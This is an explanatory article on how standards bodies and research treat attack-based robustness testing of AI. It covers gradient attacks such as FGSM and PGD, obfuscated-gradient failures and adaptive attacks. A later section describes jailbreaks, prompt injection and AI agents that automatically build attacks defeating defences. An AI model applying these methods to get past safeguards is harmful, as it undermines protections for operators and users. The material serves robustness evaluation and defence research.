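# How ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, ETSI and NIST Guidance Treat Attack-Based Testing of AI Robustness

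## Adversarial examples and the kinds of documents standards bodies publish

In an attack-based test, a tester or an algorithm makes small changes to inputs that an AI system handles correctly, looks for changes that produce a wrong output, and records how often the search succeeds. Such tests began in academic research on machine learning. ISO and IEC (jointly), the European body ETSI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since taken them up. Most of their documents on the subject describe methods without setting requirements. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does require high-risk AI systems to be robust, and European committees are writing standards that should set out the technical details.

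### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) defines the term similarly and separately defines the alteration, or perturbation, as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input". The second definition matters because changing an input's meaning can change the correct output. If a classifier outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign with a few stickers on it, the output is wrong, but it would be correct if someone had repainted the sign as a speed limit sign.

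NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. The modern method dates from 2013, when two research groups independently used a model's gradients to find changes to its input that cause errors. Most early work concerned images, and the vocabulary still reflects that, but researchers have since built adversarial examples for audio, text, malware detectors and tabular data.

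### Measuring the size of a change

Defining "slightly" requires a measure of the distance between the original input, x, and the altered input, x′. Each is a list of values, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three distances in common use.

The L0 distance counts how many values differ. For colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel counts once no matter how many of its three colour channels change. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows every pixel to change by up to that limit at once.

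The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows, measured by one of these distances. A value of ε means little without the distance and the scale of the data. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets each pixel move by about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used ε = 0.007 on photographs, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits. They defended the larger figure by arguing that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read them easily. ETSI describes ε as a number "small enough to be undetected" and gives the same 0.25 as its example, although the original argument was about legibility and a shift of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see. Carlini and Wagner concede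 that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

In a full-knowledge (white-box) attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. In a zero-knowledge (black-box) attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or attack a stand-in model and hope the results carry over. Many adversarial examples made for one model also fool another, even one with a different architecture or training set. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

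A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states which kind was used. With only two classes, the two kinds are the same because there is only one possible wrong answer.

### One step and many steps

Two attacks recur throughout the standards documents, and both rely on the way neural networks are trained. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model's output for input x poorly matches the correct label y. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

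The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which holds one number for each input value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. It then discards the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every value by the full ε in the damaging direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a targeted attack the formula takes the target label t in place of the correct label and moves downhill, towards a low loss for the wrong answer:

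x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also requires x′ in the targeted problem to remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

FGSM is cheap because it needs only one gradient. Its weakness is that a neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so a direction that raises the loss at x may stop doing so before the input has moved the full distance. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. With k counting the steps, the rule is:

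x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the budget. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. FGSM is PGD with a single step and α = ε. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from many random points inside the budget, because the loss has many peaks there and each run climbs only one.

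### An example by hand

In this example, a classifier has three inputs, weights (1, −2, 0.5) and no bias term. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it outputs "positive", which we assume is the correct answer.

The loss rises as the score falls, so the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the weight for each input. To lower the score, FGSM therefore decreases the first input, increases the second and decreases the third. With an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1, this gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The new score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.05, which changes the decision to "negative".

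PGD with α = 0.04 takes three steps to reach the same point. The first step gives (0.46, 0.24, 0.36), which scores 0.16, and the second gives (0.42, 0.28, 0.32), which scores 0.02. The third would give (0.38, 0.32, 0.28), but each value would then be 0.12 from its start, so the projection clips the point back to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The decision flips once ε exceeds 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model of this type, meaning no other change within the L∞ budget lowers the score more. So if a tester sets ε = 0.08 and the attack fails, no change of that size can flip the decision, whereas a failed attack on a deep network would not prove this.

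Random noise is a much weaker test. There are eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.1 each, and only one of them flips this decision. The gap widens with more inputs. A model with 3,000 inputs and the same average weight would have the same fall of 0.35 at ε = 0.0001, because 3,000 tiny changes all push the same way, whereas random changes of that size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples come from the largely linear behaviour of neural networks rather than from their extreme nonlinearity, as others had supposed.

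An attacker with no access to the weights could still construct an adversarial example if the system reveals its scores. Raising each of the three inputs in turn by 0.01 changes the score by +0.01, −0.02 and +0.005, which reveals the sign of every weight. This takes four queries, one for the original input and one for each change. Probing a photograph one pixel at a time would take many thousands of queries. Vassilev and colleagues name the number of queries as the main difficulty for black-box attacks, and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

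### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and the attack produces adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 60%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% normally and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, so its robust accuracy was 1%. The performance drop, which is normal accuracy minus accuracy under the tested conditions, was 97.4 percentage points.

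Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that their best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate against an iterative attack that used full knowledge of the network. It was more than 64% accurate against weaker attacks transferred from other models. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every change within ε. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is never lower than the true one.

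### Reports, specifications and standards

The documents that discuss these tests differ in standing, which their titles do not always make clear. ISO publishes International Standards, which provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It publishes technical specifications for work still under development, or when immediate agreement on a full standard is not possible, with the aim that they may later become standards. Technical reports contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, and are meant to inform rather than specify requirements.

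ETSI's *Understanding standards* makes nearly the same distinctions. An ETSI technical report contains explanatory material, while a technical specification contains technical requirements that people need quickly. The committee that drafts either type of document also approves it. A European Standard (EN) has to pass a wider vote among the national standards organisations, which then turn it into national standards.

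A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation adopted at the European Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. This definition comes from Regulation 1025/2012, which the ETSI brochure *Writing Good Standards* quotes. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a company that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

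NIST's report is not part of this system. Vassilev and colleagues, like NIST itself, describe its guidance as voluntary, and they state that the report establishes no legal standard, requirement or defence.

### "Shall", "should" and "can"

The verbs in a standards document show how binding each provision is. ISO and IEC define these verbs in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, whose 2001 wording appears in the Linux Foundation's *Definitions*. "Shall" indicates a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The 2021 edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) keeps separate clauses for the same categories.

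The verb in a testing standard shows how much weight a sentence carries for someone claiming conformity. If the standard contains the sentence "The tester shall report ε", a tester who leaves ε out cannot claim conformity. "The tester should restart PGD from several random points" is advice, which a tester may have good reason to skip. "FGSM can produce adversarial examples quickly" is a statement of fact. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as something with which compliance is not compulsory, so even "shall" binds only people who want to claim conformity, unless a law or a contract makes the standard binding on others.

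ETSI's technical report on security testing, for example, has a clause on verbs that covers "should", "may", "will" and "can", leaves out "shall", and bars "must" except in direct quotation. The report still gives advice, such as combining its techniques for generating test cases with its methods for judging results and deciding when to stop, but testers are not required to follow it.

### The bodies and their documents

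ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the artificial intelligence subcommittee of the joint technical committee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run for information technology. ETSI TC SAI is ETSI's technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence. It began as a less formal Industry Specification Group, which produced *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020). NIST is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement science, standards and technology. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint artificial intelligence committee of CEN and CENELEC. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) notes that EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the three European standardisation organisations.

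SC 42's main text on robustness testing is TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), a 31-page overview. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), by contrast, sets requirements. ETSI published it first as a technical specification and then as a European Standard, which it announced on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

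| Date | Document | Body | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | GR SAI 004 | ETSI, SAI group | Group report |
| March 2021 | TR 24029-1 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Technical report |
| December 2023 | CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Technical report, same text as the 2021 report |
| January 2024 | AI 100-2, earlier version | NIST | Voluntary guidelines |
| July 2024 | TR 104 066 | ETSI TC SAI | Technical report |
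| March 2025 | AI 100-2e2025 | NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | Voluntary guidelines |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI TC SAI | Technical specification |
| January 2026 (announced) | EN 304 223 | ETSI TC SAI | European Standard |

### European adoption without harmonisation

The December 2023 entry is the easiest to misread. CEN approved CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) on 17 December 2023, and JTC 21, which is also preparing standards for the AI Act, adopted the full text of TR 24029-1. The Slovenian and Estonian standards bodies then issued the document under national reference numbers. A reader who finds it in a national catalogue, with a European reference and JTC 21's name on it, could easily mistake it for part of the AI Act's framework.

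The CEN-CENELEC adoption of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is not a harmonised standard. It has a new cover and a European foreword, but it is still a technical report, and only a European standard can be a harmonised standard. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under the directives or regulations it supports. The ISO/IEC entry for the original report could be misleading because it shows the status "International Standard published". This is the name of a stage in ISO's workflow, and the same page correctly gives the document type as Technical Report.

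Even promotion to a full European Standard would not have been enough to link the document to a directive or regulation. EN 304 223 went through that process and contains requirements, but the Estonian catalogue also lists "None" under directives or regulations for it.

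## What an attack test can and cannot show

If a tester finds an adversarial example x′ within the budget ε, the model is vulnerable at the original input x, and anyone can confirm this by feeding x′ to the model, without having to trust the tester's method. If the tester finds nothing, the result shows only that this search, with this many steps and restarts, failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

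### Why the result is an upper bound

Inputs that withstand every change within ε survive any attack, but some vulnerable inputs may survive too. On a fixed test set, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the test does not show how much lower the true figure is.

Sampling adds a separate error. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 inputs and the model still gets 620 right, so measured robust accuracy is 62%. Another 1,000 inputs would have given a slightly different count. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, from 59% to 65%.

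This interval estimates what robust accuracy would be if the tester ran the same attack on every input the system might meet. It accounts for chance in the choice of inputs, but not for the weakness of the attack. A better attack might succeed on 300 of the 620 inputs where this one failed, and robust accuracy would then be 32%, far outside the interval. Testing 10,000 inputs with the same weak attack would only narrow the interval to about ±1 point around the same misleading number. True robust accuracy is probably no higher than the interval's upper end, about 65%, but it could be below the lower end.

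*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of protecting AI agents that look at web pages, including simple JPEG compression, which may remove an attacker's changes. With compression, accuracy was 40.0% (interval 28.3% to 51.7%) against an attacker who did not know about it, and 8.3% (interval 1.7% to 16.7%) against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The intervals do not overlap, but both can be statistically sound because each describes the result of a different attack.

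Testers can tighten the bound by combining attacks. Suppose attack A fails on 620 of 1,000 inputs and attack B fails on 650. B is weaker overall, but if it succeeds on some inputs where A fails, perhaps only 560 inputs withstand both. The combined figure of 56% is then the better one to report. Adding another attack can lower this figure but never raise it, which is why Athalye and colleagues suggest taking the best attack for each input rather than just the best attack overall.

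### How a search can fail on a vulnerable model

Most of the attacks in the standards documents follow a gradient, so anything that spoils the gradient makes a model look robust. Suppose the three-input classifier from earlier, with weights (1, −2, 0.5), now rounds every input to one decimal place before applying the weights. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) still scores 0.3, but tiny changes to it no longer affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero for all three inputs, and FGSM has no direction in which to move. The attack fails, and the tester records the model as robust to it. Yet the classifier is no safer than before, because the adversarial example (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) passes through the rounding unchanged and still scores −0.05.

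Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe several causes. Rounding and similar operations leave the gradient missing or wrong. Random changes to the input make the gradient from one run unreliable for the next. Very long chains of computation can make the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large. They also developed ways around each problem. For an operation like rounding, the attacker runs the model as normal but leaves out the rounding when calculating the gradient. In the example above, this recovers the signs of the weights, and FGSM finds (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in one step. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

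They then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against full-knowledge attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks stayed within each paper's own threat model and defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of on/off values, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and measured 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible".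 An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The original results sometimes showed signs of trouble. Adversarial examples made for another model had cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the supposedly stronger full-knowledge attack left it at 80%. That should not happen, because an attacker with full knowledge could also submit the transferred examples. Results are also suspicious if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if random guessing succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or if a larger budget does not produce more errors. Researchers soon treated the absence of these signs as evidence that nothing was wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that problems can exist without these signs.

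### Re-testing published defences

By 2020 almost everyone who proposed a defence also reported an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from the leading conferences and defeated all of them with existing techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues offered their results to the designers, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

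Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their score of 13 out of 13 is not a failure rate for the whole field. However, they reported on every defence they selected, and all 13 had passed peer review. A published adaptive attack can therefore greatly overstate a defence's robustness, even when the people who ran it tried to do it properly. NIST's call for adaptive attacks draws on this research.

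Designing a new attack for each defence takes expert time, and a standard procedure would be much easier to apply. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed one, called AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as a survivor only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in their loss function. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a zero-knowledge attack that tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

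Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that required far more computation. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, so sampling could explain a few of the smallest differences, but not gaps of 30 points.

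The results for individual models show how much depends on the choice of attack. These are accuracies in per cent on CIFAR10, from Croce and Hein:

| Model | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
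| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

k-Winners-Take-All, which was also among the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the output jump about, and the gradient is of little use. FAB found no adversarial examples at all, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, brought accuracy down to about 20%. With the model by Pang and colleagues, the two versions of PGD gave 89% and zero. Croce and Hein trace failures of this kind to the usual loss: when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can be enough to hide it from the attack.

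A tester who ran only one of these attacks could have reported in good faith that a model with no robustness was 89% robust. The methods named in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 have the same problem, since a model can pass one and fail another.

The table also shows that strong attacks do not break every defence. Adversarial training lost only three points, and later models have improved on it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% for an L∞ budget of 8/255. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each model's best known accuracy separately from its accuracy under AutoAttack, because another attack may lower the figure.

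Designers can also end up building a defence that defeats a fixed test procedure without being robust, even if they don't mean to. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that add a second, "dummy" output for every class. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards the dummy-cat output, and the system reports "cat" for either output. An attack that only tries to make the ordinary cat score lose will usually end up at dummy cat, so the final answer is still right. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that pushes down both scores together. It cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type to 29.52%, from 58.61% under AutoAttack, which was poorly suited to testing this defence.

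Better attacks can only lower the upper bound. Formal verification provides a lower bound by using the model's equations to prove that no change within ε can alter the answer for a given input. The share of correctly classified inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For one model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein give a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound from AutoAttack of 93.96%, so the true figure for that test set lies within a 0.64-point range. Bounds this close are rare. Verifying large networks takes a great deal of computation, and approximations that need less often fail to prove robustness that exists. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that models with provable guarantees could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR10 at large budgets. A proof also holds only for the chosen inputs, distance and ε.

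### Language models, and attacks that AI systems build

Attacks on language models usually have no perturbation limit ε, because the attacker can write whatever text seems likely to work. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce material it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them follows them instead of carrying out its user's task. Testers normally report the attack success rate, where a higher number means a weaker defence.

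Much of this testing repeated old mistakes, with many researchers running only a fixed list of known attack prompts or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones.

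Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the participants, because many people tried and one success was enough, but it still shows that an automated test alone can miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation cannot prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

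Later studies have found defences that hold up better, but their results are hard to interpret. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an automated adaptive method to attack five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to the minimum. The success rate rose again against four of them, but not against the fifth, Progent. This is evidence in Progent's favour, since the same method beat the other four, but it comes from only one search. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that hand-written adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It takes these low rates as a sign that attack methods have fallen behind defences, and describes finding strong attacks on frontier models as an unsolved problem. A low success rate alone does not show whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak.

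AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and adds 24 cleaned-up versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives a description of the defence and its code, and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it. In the final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations.

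The other 63% are not necessarily secure. The collection includes defences that people had already broken in published papers, and Carlini and colleagues found that giving an early agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. At that stage, an agent's failure reflected its own limits at least as much as the strength of the defence.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. They started with more than 30 existing methods and their results, then proposed, coded and tested improvements in a loop. Against one language model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Few of the ideas were new. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse without those methods to draw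 on. *Claudini* argues that automated search like this should be the minimum standard for testing a defence, which seems reasonable. Newer models have replaced those used in both studies, so agents today can probably do better, and a lack of resources is becoming a weaker excuse for not running an adaptive attack.

### Does the worst case within ε matter?

One could still doubt that these tests measure anything useful, because few real attackers have a model's parameters, as NIST's report acknowledges. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the possibility that a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of the model may still be good enough against a weaker one. Real attackers also have no reason to limit themselves to changes too small to see. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) excludes pixel-level changes. Its attacker puts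 visible text on a web page, sees only what the system returns, and can refine the text over up to ten rounds of queries.

Most errors involve no attacker searching for the worst possible combination of pixel changes. Some are caused by ordinary conditions such as fog. In the three-input example, only one of the eight ways of moving every input by 0.1 flipped the decision. So a robust accuracy of 62% does not mean that the model will get 38% of its everyday inputs wrong.

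Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the dataset and budget. With exact architecture matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. The added robustness may not be worth this loss of accuracy in a system that nobody has any reason to attack.

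The usual reply about the attacker's knowledge comes from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets leak. Secrecy helps for a while, and in the JPEG example accuracy was more than 30 points higher with it. But it often helps less than the defender hopes. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that depends on a hidden prompt, and their search beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information. Square Attack did most of the damage to k-Winners-Take-All without access to its parameters.

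Athalye and colleagues accept that designers may keep some things secret, but say a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. They also see no point in artificially limiting the attacker's computing power, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right for a difference of nine seconds, but needing much more computation does deter attackers. Nasr and colleagues allow that some systems are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they do not count a defence as safe if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

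The correct answer rarely changes within the small budget ε, so a tester can count errors automatically instead of judging thousands of altered pictures by eye. The budget is not a prediction of what attackers will do, but it does support an inference in one direction. An attacker who can make both these small changes and larger ones can do at least as much damage as one restricted to ε. Low robust accuracy therefore indicates that the system is also vulnerable to the wider threat, provided that attackers can alter its inputs this finely.

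High robust accuracy under one distance measure may not carry over to another. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks that use a different measure. For example, a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still misread a stop sign with stickers on it.

Critics are right that an attack test does not estimate how often ordinary conditions such as fog, a scratched lens or an unusual accent will cause errors. To find that out, a tester has to collect or simulate those conditions and measure how much performance drops. A model can do well on that test and fail the attack test completely, or the other way round.

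## Where ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 places attacks among its methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This is broad enough to cover attacks that alter inputs on purpose as well as ordinary conditions such as fog, although the definition does not mention attackers. According to a note, the report mainly deals with changes in input data, such as a move to a different domain, but the definition is worded broadly so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances.

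No real system can meet the definition if it is read literally. The definition also judges a system against its own baseline performance, so a classifier that is right half the time in all conditions would count as perfectly robust. ISO/IEC immediately qualifies the definition by asking how robust a particular system needs to be, which leaves each organisation to set its own goals.

### From goals to a decision in six steps

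ISO/IEC describes a typical assessment as follows:

1. State the robustness goals. The assessor identifies what to test and which metrics will show success, and stakeholders may then approve these criteria.
2. Plan the tests. The assessor chooses methods, sets up the environment and decides what data to use, including edge cases. This produces a written testing protocol, for which ISO/IEC points to the investigation plans used in clinical trials.
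3. Run the tests according to the protocol, in the real world, in simulation or both.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the metrics chosen in step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the system met the objective. If it did not, return to an earlier step.

An attack-based test fits the first five steps well. The protocol for a road-sign classifier could name the attack, the distance measure, the value of ε, the number of steps and restarts, and the 1,000 pictures to attack. Writing this down in advance matters because a tester who picks ε after seeing the results can make the same model look strong or weak.

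Step 6 fits less well. ISO/IEC's examples of responses to a failure are adding goals, adding or changing metrics, considering other aspects and re-planning the tests. The list ends in "etc.", but every example changes the assessment rather than the model. The process also repeats when the system fails and stops when it passes. This is backwards for attack tests, because a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The key to ISO/IEC's flowchart includes the label "incomplete, incorrect or insufficient", which an assessor could apply to a pass obtained with a weak attack, but the step descriptions give no criteria for doing so.

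### What counts as a well-defined goal

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states that goals need to be well defined. Its example of a poorly defined goal is that a network be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. Whether a network meets this goal depends on the inputs, since it may cope with a new distribution within the same domain but fail completely on inputs from a different domain.

ISO/IEC's improved version of the goal keeps the original sentence and adds that inputs come from the same domain and can be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that the assessor can use the metrics the report lists. This is better, and "hypothetical" allows for pixel changes that no camera would produce. But the goal still has no dataset, no limit on the size of the change and no pass mark, even though ISO/IEC elsewhere defines a robustness property assessed by statistical methods as one or more thresholds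 on metrics that must hold on some test data.

"Robust to adversarial examples" would be just as vague. There are at least two ways to make it precise for the road-sign classifier:

- Accuracy is at least 60% under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel.
- Accuracy is at least 60% after PGD with 100 steps and 10 random restarts, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

The first is presumably what the system's owner wants, but an attack can only disprove it, not prove it. A test can settle the second, but the result depends partly on PGD. A careful assessor would state the first as the goal and the second as the evidence for it. ISO/IEC's advice on goals includes no warning that the two differ.

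### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sorts assessment methods into three classes. With statistical methods, the assessor takes reproducible measurements on specified datasets and checks them against a target, such as a maximum number of defective units. Formal methods prove that a property holds across a whole domain of inputs, for example that a system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods use experimentation, observation and expert judgement to determine whether the system behaves satisfactorily in the scenarios tested.

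Secondary accounts of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 can be unreliable. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes formal methods as measuring performance against fixed metrics, which is much closer to the report's statistical class. It also credits the report with a "comprehensive standardized assessment approach", although the report's stated scope is only to provide background on existing methods.

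None of the clause headings in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 mentions attacks. The clause on empirical methods has headings for field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. ISO/IEC defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations it is intended for, possibly with a restricted group of users.

ISO sells the full text of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and the free preview ends early in clause 6, before the clause on empirical methods. The best free guide to the rest is the bibliography in ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian national adoption. Its numbering matches the citations in the preview, which run in order up to number 16. If the later references also follow the order of the text, entries 33 to 53 belong to the empirical clause. They include a trial of automated border control at Stansted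 Airport, a study of clinics using deep learning to detect diabetic eye disease, and a field test of six systems that advise on when to spray winter wheat with fungicide. In most of these, people observed how a system performed in use rather than searching for the input that would make it perform worst.

"Empirical" also has a different meaning in machine learning research, where it covers any result that comes from an experiment rather than a proof. Nasr and colleagues used it in that sense when they wrote about the limits of empirical evaluation. ISO/IEC does not say which class attacks belong to, so the last column of this table applies its definitions to some common tests:

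| Test | Usual term in machine learning | Class under TR 24029-1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with fixed settings on 1,000 fixed pictures | Empirical | Statistical |
| Adaptive attack on a particular defence | Empirical | Empirical in its design, statistical in its measurement |
| Experts improvising attacks by hand | Empirical | Empirical |
| Proof that no change within ε alters the answer | Formal or certified | Formal |
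| Field trial | Empirical | Empirical |

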